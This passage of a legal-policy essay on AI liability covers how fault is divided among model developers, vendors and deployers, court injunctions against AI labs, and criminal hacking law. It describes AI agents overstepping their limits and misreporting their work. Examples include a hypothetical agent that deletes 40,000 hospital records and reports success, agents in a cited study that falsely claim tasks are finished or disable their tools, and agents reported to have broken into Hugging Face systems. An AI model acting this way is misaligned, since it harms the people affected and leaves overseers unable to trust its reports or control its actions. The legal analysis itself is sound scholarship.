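Weil's version deals with the problem more directly by tying the amount of insurance required to what a model can do. A start-up that adapts an existing model to answer questions about train tickets would need little or none. Exempting companies with low revenue would be a mistake, because a small company with a dangerous model would be least able to pay for a disaster. If it couldn't find an insurer, it could still sell the model to a company that could, or build a less dangerous model.

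## Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

Often one company trains a model, another sells it to a hospital or a bank, and the buyer decides what to connect it to. After an accident, each can argue that one of the others should have prevented it.

### The hospital case

In a hypothetical case, a hospital group buys an AI agent to manage its appointments. The vendor built the agent on a model it rents over the internet from a large developer. The vendor's manual recommends giving the agent read-only access to the booking system for eight weeks, then having a member of staff approve every deletion. The hospital group wants the agent working before winter, so its managers connect it in two weeks and turn the approvals off.

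One Friday evening a booking clerk tells the agent to clear out duplicate appointments. It deletes 40,000 records, many of which were not duplicates, and reports that it has finished. One of the deleted appointments was a follow-up scan, and the patient's doctors find her tumour seven months late. Her loss comes to $2m.

| | What they controlled | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and tests, and the vendor's access to it | That agents sometimes delete things they shouldn't, but nothing about this hospital group |
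| Vendor | The agent's tools and default settings | That customers often turn approvals off |
| Hospital group | The timetable, the agent's permissions and the backups | What the manual advised, and that they had ignored it |
| Clerk | The wording of one request | That the agent usually did as asked, but not that approvals were off |

A developer in 2026 could hardly claim to be surprised that an agent did damage or misreported its work. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had their own email accounts and file systems. Some agents took destructive actions, and several reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client. But the researchers had given the agents very broad permissions, so the results are also evidence against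 a hospital group that gives its agents the same permissions.

### Tools, employees and components

The hospital group can't blame the AI agent. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a computer program is an instrument of the person using it, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot wrongly suggested that passengers could book first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", according to the law firm Lerners. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt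 $650.88 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man because its chatbot provided inaccurate information*).

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. It also leaves the user of a tool with the defence that it was careful, since the tribunal still had to find that Air Canada had been careless. Employers have no such defence for their staff. They are vicariously liable, which means they pay for an employee's negligence at work even if they trained and supervised that employee well. If the clerk had carelessly deleted the records by hand, the hospital group would owe the patient damages. When software makes the same mistake, the patient has to prove that the hospital group was careless or that the product was defective. Here the missing approvals make carelessness easy to prove, but a hospital group that had followed the manual might owe her nothing.

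The developer will say that it supplied only a component. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a component's seller is liable if the component itself was defective. The seller is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. Renting a general model to thousands of vendors probably doesn't count as substantial participation, but sending engineers to help design the booking agent might.

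California's AB 316 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a complete defence. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) points out that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on a vendor's responsibility for how customers use its software concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

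American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it only sold software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated rejecting candidates to Workday's tools. She asked Workday to imagine a vendor that sells employers a tool it knows screens out graduates of historically black colleges, without the employers knowing. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless they knew. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that if the vendor were exempt as well, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

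The ruling is compatible with treating software as an instrument, because the agent in Lin's analysis is Workday, the company. Nor does the ruling make every software maker an agent. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Lin accepted that spreadsheet and email programs don't qualify, because employers have not delegated responsibility to them. The hospital's patient could not use the ruling directly, since it interprets discrimination statutes, but she could borrow its reasoning about a vendor that takes over part of its customer's job.

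No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In June 2026, Judge Lin rejected most of the company's objections to new claims under California law, according to *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026). In September, the plaintiffs asked her to let them represent a class that could include millions of applicants. They argue that Workday applies common screening logic across employers, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

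On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the request and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had already joined the age discrimination claim. Workday argued that every customer configures the platform differently and makes its own hiring decisions, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Lin plans to hold a hearing on the class in March 2027.

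The hospital's vendor would make much the same argument about the approvals, and its case would be stronger because it can show exactly which setting the customer changed. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say suing individually would be unrealistically expensive, so the argument would also be a way for Workday to avoid most of the claims.

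### Splitting the bill

Suppose a jury assigns 60% of the fault for the patient's injury to the hospital group, 25% to the vendor and 15% to the developer, but the vendor is bankrupt. Of the patient's $2m in damages, $1.6m is for medical costs and lost income, and $0.4m is for pain and suffering.

| Rule | Hospital group pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $1.6m | $0.4m | $2m |
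| California's mixed rule | $1.52m | $0.38m | $1.9m |
| Shares by fault | $1.2m | $0.3m | $1.5m |

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $2m from any company at fault. That company can then bring a contribution claim, a lawsuit to make the others repay their shares. A contribution claim against the bankrupt vendor is worthless, so the table assumes that the other two divide its $0.5m in proportion to their fault. If each company owes only its own share, the patient bears that loss instead. California uses joint liability for financial losses and separate shares for pain and suffering. Other states apply the two rules differently.

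The choice of rule can also change how long a developer tests. The hypothetical company in the launch-date model would wait 1.4 months if it expected to pay for all of a $400bn harm, but would launch immediately if it expected to pay only 15% ($60bn). Joint and several liability would restore the delay, because no hospital group or vendor could pay the other $340bn, leaving the developer to pay it. The developer can fairly object that it would be paying mostly for other people's mistakes. But unlike the patient, it can decide whom to supply and on what conditions.

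### What contracts can and can't shift

Companies try to settle these disputes in advance. Dickinson Wright reports that one large provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" when the provider's AI makes a mistake.

Anthropic's *K12 terms*, written for schools, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and require it to warn users not to rely on the model's factual claims without checking them. Anthropic has used the same clauses in its terms for US government buyers. Its *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for the outside marketplaces through which some customers get its models. OpenAI's business agreement of January 2026 states that OpenAI and the customer "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors", according to Loyal Agents, a site that collects such terms. That clause is meant to keep each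 company from being held responsible for the other's actions, but courts generally look at what the parties do. Lin, for instance, looked at which hiring functions employers had delegated to Workday.

An indemnity goes further, because one party promises to cover the other's damages and legal costs. Google's terms include such a promise from business users, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Other indemnities protect the customer. In one that ConductAtlas summarises, Anthropic covers intellectual property claims over authorised uses of its models, but this would not cover claims over deleted medical appointments. If the hospital group had indemnified the vendor and the vendor had indemnified the developer, the hospital group could end up paying the entire $2m for an accident that was 60% its fault.

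None of this reduces what the patient can claim, because she isn't a party to the contract. The developer's duty not to injure strangers comes from tort law, so the developer can't remove it through a contract with somebody else. If the hospital group can't honour its indemnity, the developer still has to pay her whatever it owes. Courts may also refuse to enforce a clause that shields a company from its own gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, so the words "solely responsible" may not protect a developer that knew its model was dangerous. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive prohibits companies from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people.

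The clauses matter more for the hospital group's own losses. Suppose restoring the records costs $3m. That loss is purely financial, so the hospital group probably has to rely on its contract, and commercial software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees.

### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives deployers duties that a contract can't remove. It distinguishes deployers from providers, the companies that put systems on the market under their own names. In the hospital case, the vendor is the provider of the agent, and the developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

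Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they think it has become dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

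An agent that only books appointments probably isn't high-risk, so the hospital group could ignore the manual without breaching Article 26. An agent that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first is high-risk, because the Act lists emergency triage.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. If the hospital group turned its booking agent into a triage agent, it would take over the provider's much heavier duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The vendor would normally have to give the group the necessary information and technical access, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

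These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until the duties apply, a European hospital that rushed a triage agent into service would be held accountable mainly under national negligence law and data protection law.

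### The cheapest precaution

One way to divide responsibility is to assign it to whoever could have prevented the accident most cheaply. Making that party pay for the harm gives them a reason to take the precaution. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar and later a judge, developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

In the hospital case, the managers only had to leave the approvals on. Suppose that would have cost the hospital group $5,000 in staff time. Getting all 400 of the vendor's customers to do the same would cost $2m, but for $50,000 the vendor could have redesigned the agent so that customers can't turn off approvals for mass deletions. If the vendor knew that many customers would ignore the manual, it was the cheapest avoider of this kind of accident, even if the hospital group could most cheaply have avoided this one. The developer might have to spend millions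 on training its model to ask before deleting anything, and the training might not work every time.

Judges don't usually have figures like these, and each party will produce estimates that favour itself. Preventing many accidents also takes precautions from more than one party. If the vendor pays for everything, the hospital group has less reason to keep backups.

### How the person and the agent shared the planning

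Yao would instead examine the agent's log to see who planned the harmful step. A court would look for a goal a person had set and a chain of actions connecting that goal to the harm. It would then check whether the agent had permission for the step and whether the agent took a risky action, such as an irreversible deletion, without asking for confirmation.

The clerk set a goal and the agent chose how to achieve it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose methods the client generally isn't liable for. The clerk would therefore bear little or no blame, and the court would turn to the companies that let the agent delete records unsupervised. The hospital group would still bear some of the blame, because Yao thinks knowingly relaxing the controls can count against a user.

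If the agent had started cancelling staff contracts, which have nothing to do with duplicate appointments, Yao would call it "autonomous drift" and hold the developer strictly liable. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", the legal term for abandoning the job to do something else, for which the employer isn't liable. Yao's approach conflicts with the rule that software is its user's instrument. Dickinson Wright argues that under this rule, a company can't say its agent went off on a frolic. The comparison is also weak in practice because an AI agent, unlike a human contractor or employee, can't be sued for its own mistakes. Yao's approach therefore works only if the victim can find a developer able to pay.

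The proposal protects employees well. Mukherjee and Chang warn of "moral crumple zones", a term for people who take the blame for a machine they barely controlled, and the clerk could easily become one of them. Logs are also easier for jurors to understand than competing cost estimates, and Yao would hold missing logs against whichever company controlled them. But the proposal gives less guidance on how to divide liability between the vendor and the developer. In one of Yao's examples, an agent asked to arrange a speaking slot at Davos agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000, and Yao concludes that "the developer, tool provider, or deployer" may be liable. Calabresi's test is more useful for choosing among them.

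### Models that nobody can recall

Both approaches work less well for open-weight models. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, change it and run it. The developer can't switch those copies off, correct them or see how people use them.

If the vendor had built its booking agent on an open model, the analysis would change little. The vendor would still choose the default settings, and it or the hospital group would still hold the logs. The case is harder when an anonymous user strips out the model's safeguards and directs it to attack hospitals. That person could have prevented the harm simply by not attacking, but the victims may never find the attacker or recover any money. The developer may be the only party a court can reach, and its last chance to prevent the attack was before it published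 the weights.

Open release therefore makes testing beforehand more valuable. A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. If withdrawal would prevent 80% of the $400bn harm, the imaginary company would expect to pay only $80bn, which is too little to justify any delay. If it published the weights, it could not withdraw the model and should wait the full 1.4 months.

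Yao does not discuss open models. The proposal relies on developers building in checks that an agent is still pursuing its user's goal, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those checks. Liability could naturally shift to whoever removed them, but it is hard to say how much someone must change a model before they become liable. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the new model's provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but removing safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that.

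Open licences usually supply the model "as is", which may bind the person who downloads it but doesn't bind an injured patient. The patient could still claim that publishing the model was negligent, since developers know that people remove safeguards. The developer would point to benefits such as letting hospitals keep patient data on their own servers and letting outside researchers study the model. If courts made developers pay for everything strangers did with their weights, companies with assets to lose would probably stop publishing them. Hospitals that wanted an open model would then have to get one from a developer that no court could reach.

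## Court orders to stop or restrict development

A judge can order a company not to publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall once they are public. Such an order, called an injunction, can come before anyone is injured, unlike damages, which compensate people afterward. An injunction can also slow a developer directly by banning a training run or a release until the company has done more safety work.

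An injunction works even on a company that couldn't pay for a disaster it caused. In the $4tn example, the threat of damages made the imaginary company wait only 1.6 months when it should have waited six. If a judge ordered it to wait six months, it would probably comply, because courts can fine or jail people who disobey. However, the judge would have to know that six months was about right, and might have to decide before seeing most of the evidence.

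### When a judge will act before trial

A case can take years to reach trial, so a plaintiff who needs a faster order can ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends. The US Supreme Court set the test for federal courts in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar exercises that might hurt whales. The plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm (harm that money can't put right) in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. The Court said that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and that the need to train sailors outweighed the harm to whales in any case. A developer that claims to be competing with China would probably cite that second point.

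Elon Musk faced this test in February 2025, when he asked a federal judge to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called such orders "extraordinary" and "rarely granted", according to Entrepreneur's *Musk v Altman*. She also called his claim of irreparable harm a "stretch", according to ABC News' *Judge says Elon Musk's claims of harm from OpenAI are a 'stretch'*. She refused the order the next month. But Musk was a billionaire with a rival company, and money could have compensated him for most of what he stood to lose. People who fear being killed by an AI system have a stronger claim of irreparable harm, if they can show that the danger is real.

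California courts consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and whether wrongly refusing the order would do more harm than wrongly granting it. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other. When a government sues under a statute that expressly allows injunctions and will probably win, judges presume that refusing the order would harm the public more than granting it would harm the defendant.

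### Florida's motion against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, claims a similar advantage. He sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, and his office wants Altman held personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct". The ten claims include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

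On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. It would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and outside approval. It would also stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, advertising it as safe, or letting it speak in the first person, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). Uthmeier argues that the state only has to show a substantial likelihood of success, because Florida's consumer protection statute expressly authorises injunctions.

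Even if Uthmeier is right about the test, his evidence supports some of these orders better than others. Research on lonely teenagers supports restrictions on selling ChatGPT to teenagers but has little bearing on whether OpenAI should train another model in California. He relies on the agents' break-ins and AI executives' warnings for the order on training, and he would have to connect both to a violation of Florida law.

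OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the Florida State University shooting, which prompted the state's investigation. In response to the state's motion, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Altman has reserved the defence that Florida's courts have no jurisdiction over him.

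Much of the dispute so far has been about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court in July, arguing that a claim about children's data depended on federal law. Florida said OpenAI was trying to delay the case. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the case had then spent at least seven weeks before Judge Aileen Cannon without a ruling on which court should hear it. It was evidently back in state court by the time Uthmeier filed his motion. The motion was still pending on 12 November, 45 days after he filed it, according to court records cited in a Reuters story that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. That is quick for a court, but OpenAI's researchers could train and release a model in the same time.

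### California's Unfair Competition Law

Two of the other suits depend on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Some weigh its harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it conflicts with a policy set out in a statute. Judges can order a company to stop and to return money it took, but they can't award damages. The state attorney general and certain local prosecutors can sue without having lost anything. Since 2004 everyone else has had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

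Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, used this law to sue OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. LASST alleges that the Hugging Face break-in violated Penal Code section 502, which forbids "knowingly" accessing a computer without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Only the owner or lessee of the computer or its data can sue under section 502 itself, so LASST treats the alleged crime as an unlawful business practice. It wants an order to keep OpenAI's systems from accessing other people's computers without permission.

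OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Its best argument is probably that nobody at the company knew about the break-in at the time. LASST cites AB 316, the California law that stops a defendant from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but lack of knowledge is a different defence, which the law doesn't mention. The law also covers AI that is alleged to have harmed "the plaintiff", and LASST wasn't hacked. The group also alleges that OpenAI disabled safeguards and then failed to supervise the agents carefully, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Those allegations sound more like negligence or recklessness than knowledge.

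LASST must also show that it has standing, a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue. It says it spent staff time and resources on the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had diverted staff to deal with an insurer's policy. Such work doesn't count if it was preparation for the lawsuit. Federal courts are stricter, which gives LASST a good reason to prefer a state court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation can't "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against something.

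According to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. If only direct victims could sue, a developer could keep its conduct out of court by staying on good terms with them. But voters tightened California's unfair competition law in 2004 because lawyers had used it to extract settlements from small businesses on behalf of clients who had lost nothing. A group that campaigns on AI safety can say that almost any AI accident took up its employees' time.

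### Public nuisance

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege public nuisance as well as deceptive advertising, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or a usable road. A court can order a company to end the nuisance and pay to clean it up, so the claim suits a plaintiff who wants the company to change its behaviour. Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2026 New Mexico won an order of this kind against Meta for $567m, on top of a $375m penalty.

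Courts disagree about whether selling a product can be a nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for lead in old houses because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465m opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing of a lawful product. The eight attorneys general could easily get different rulings.

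The states want financial penalties as well as changes to ChatGPT. Reuters reported that they also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attributes this demand to Arkansas alone. OpenAI did not respond to either outlet's request for comment on the suits, though it has defended its safety measures in general. One of the states alleges that the public has already suffered irreparable harm, including deaths, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. A judge will want different evidence for the threat of collapse, which is a prediction, than for the deaths and cyberattacks, which have already happened.

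On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed the broadest suit, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, in San Francisco. Whitmer is one of their lawyers. The groups combine the two legal theories, arguing that the companies break the Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. Meta declined to comment when the groups sued, and the others did not immediately respond.

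The complaint from the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other groups lists real incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents would support an order covering particular kinds of agent. They don't come close to justifying a ban on all new models, so the groups rely on predictions by the companies' leaders to argue for one.

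### What executives' warnings prove

Plaintiffs can quote many warnings from the leaders of AI companies. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Musk has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and in 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The hearsay rule doesn't exclude these quotations, because a party's own statements are generally admissible against it.

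These statements are good evidence that the speakers knew about the risk in general terms, but much weaker evidence of how large it is. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and it was at least partly a joke, since he went on to say that there would be great companies in the meantime. Musk made his in 2014, about a year before he co-founded OpenAI. Amodei's 25% is a serious estimate, but it covers everything that might go wrong with AI, and he didn't derive it from measurements of a particular model.

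A judge also can't determine from these numbers what an injunction would achieve. A one-year ban on five companies might reduce the risk from Amodei's 25% to 20% if they spent the year on safety research. It might also raise it to 30% if a less careful developer took the lead. The plaintiffs need expert evidence, not just quotations, about how an injunction would change the risk.

Uthmeier also cites the warnings to support his motion, which he calls "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Altman had told the UN Security Council on 23 September that companies shouldn't train models unless they can make a very strong case that humans will keep control of them. But supporting a rule for every developer doesn't mean agreeing that OpenAI should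 stop alone.

OpenAI's voluntary pause may help Florida more than anything Altman said, because the company can't easily claim now that a pause would ruin it. It could argue instead that the pause makes a court order unnecessary, but judges are usually sceptical of that argument when the defendant is free to start again.

### Weighing an unlikely catastrophe

Judge Posner, who refused to impose strict liability in the railway car case, wrote a formula for preliminary injunctions in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant the order only if

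P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it.

A six-month order would cost the imaginary company $6bn and reduce the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.05%. The last column shows how likely the plaintiff must be to win at trial for the formula to support an order.

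| Size of the disaster | Expected harm avoided (Hp) | Cost to the company (Hd) | Chance of winning needed (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400bn | $3.8bn | $6bn | 61% |
| $4tn | $38bn | $6bn | 14% |

If the possible disaster is large enough, then, even a plaintiff with a rather weak case should get the order. *Winter* conflicts with this because it requires that the harm be likely, and a harm with a 1% chance isn't likely, however terrible it would be. Federal appeals courts disagree about how far *Winter* still lets a judge trade one factor against another. California's test gives judges more room to make that trade.

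If judges require proof that harm is likely, they can't stop a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone, even though no court could provide a remedy afterwards. Without that requirement, anyone could halt a new technology by describing a large enough disaster and asserting that its probability is above zero. A sensible judge would probably want the 1% estimate to be based on tests of the actual model or on similar accidents. LASST has an easier task because its suit concerns a kind of harm that has already occurred, but it still has to show that the harm might recur despite OpenAI's improved monitoring.

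The formula also assumes that the plaintiff bears the harm. A state can claim to represent everyone who might be hurt, but an advocacy group would have to persuade the judge to count the public's losses along with its own.

Courts also normally require private plaintiffs to post a bond to compensate the defendant if the preliminary order turns out to be wrong. For the imaginary company, the bond could be $6bn, which is more than any advocacy group has. Judges can usually excuse a state from posting a bond, so Florida's motion is the more practical threat. The four nonprofits could avoid the bond by waiting for a final order, but by then the companies may have released several more generations of models.

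### Free speech

Courts have recognised since at least *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment can protect computer code. Judges are especially reluctant to forbid speech in advance. A developer could argue that banning a model is like banning a book, and the argument would be strongest for open weights, which the developer publishes.

A free speech defence doesn't help against LASST, since the First Amendment doesn't protect breaking into a server. It doesn't protect misleading advertisements either. A ban on training is harder to classify, but a court could treat it as regulating an engineering process rather than the finished model's output. Florida's demand that ChatGPT stop using the first person looks the most vulnerable, because it dictates ChatGPT's wording. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reported that the parties to a private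 case were also contesting the free speech defence in October.

Judges have occasionally banned publication because it might cause a catastrophe. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, partly because wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. Six months later a newspaper published much the same information, and the government dropped the case. An order against publishing a model's weights could fail in the same way if another developer released a similar model.

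### Defining "safe enough"

An injunction must be specific enough for the defendant to know what it forbids. The plaintiffs have asked for orders that would require a judge to do very different things.

| Order sought | Plaintiff | What the judge would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's systems must stay out of other people's computers unless authorised | LASST | Whether a break-in happened |
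| OpenAI must not develop new models without independent safeguards and approval | Florida | Who counts as independent, and whether they approved |
| OpenAI must not develop self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values | Arkansas, and perhaps the other seven states | Whether a model is aligned, which nobody can yet measure reliably |
| Five companies must not develop or deploy new models | Four nonprofits | Whether an updated model is a new one |

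LASST's order is the easiest to check, but it comes close to telling OpenAI to obey the law, and courts dislike orders that do only that. It would also let OpenAI decide how much testing is enough, and the judge would learn of a mistake only after the next break-in. Florida's version would require approval beforehand, but an outside reviewer, rather than the judge, would have to decide how much testing is enough, with no agreed standard to apply.

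Judges can get expert help. The 2002 judgment that settled the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three technical experts, which monitored the company until 2011. But the judgment specified fairly precisely what Microsoft had to do, such as sharing certain technical information with competitors. A committee that had to decide whether a model was safe would have much more discretion.

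Developers will say that legislators or a specialised agency should decide whether to stop or restrict development. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court refused to use the Unfair Competition Law to police staffing levels in nursing homes, because a state health department was better equipped to do it. Plaintiffs can answer that nursing homes had a regulator with authority over staffing, whereas no agency decides whether a frontier model is safe enough to train. If courts also decline to decide, developers will decide for themselves.

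### Consumer protection investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is the closest thing to a national regulator with general powers over these companies. On 30 September it confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. By 1 October it had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, the FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported.

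Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The second requirement is easy to apply to the July incident, because the people whose accounts the agents used didn't know about it and so couldn't avoid it. The first is harder to apply, because Hugging Face is a business and the agents obtained only limited private data. The FTC would have a simpler case if it found that a company had promised customers safeguards that it didn't use.

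The FTC has used the unfairness test to stop a company from using an AI system. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition without reasonable precautions, and that the system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. FTC settlements typically last 20 years, so the agency also has experience with long-term supervision. But Rite Aid could run its shops without facial recognition, and an AI developer would fight much harder to keep its main product. President Trump has also resisted calls to slow AI development, which makes an FTC order to pause training unlikely while he is in office.

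California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may be better placed to act. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident and other cybersecurity incidents and risks. He said developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" not to carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If Bonta sued under the Unfair Competition Law, he would not have to prove that his office had lost money, so he could bring LASST's case without its standing problem. He could also ask for up to $2,500 per violation, which is trivial for a single break-in but might add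 up if a court counted every unauthorised access separately.

### Orders that bind only some competitors

Pusateri said that OpenAI wanted to work with Florida on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". This is a fair objection to Florida's ban on new models, since OpenAI's customers could move to Anthropic or Google. The nonprofits' suit reduces the problem by naming five developers, but it leaves out Chinese developers, which a judge in San Francisco would have great difficulty controlling.

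The objection is much weaker against LASST's order, which would only stop OpenAI from doing something that is already illegal for its rivals. A company can't excuse breaking a law by showing that its competitors break it too. But no law generally forbids training a new model, so a judge who banned one company from doing it would be making a new rule for that company while its competitors carried on.

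## Criminal liability and the personal responsibility of executives

When a company pays a fine or obeys a court order, the managers who chose the launch date may lose very little. A prison sentence would fall on them directly, and it would work even when the company can't pay damages for the harm it caused. But criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have wanted their agents to break into other people's computers.

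### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its offences differ in what the defendant must have known or intended about both the access to the computer and the resulting harm.

| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm | Longest usual sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional | None required | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
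| Fraud, (a)(4) | Knowing | Intent to defraud | 5 years |
| Damage by sending code or commands, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending them | Intentional | 10 years, more if people are badly hurt |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years |
| Other damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | None required | 1 year |

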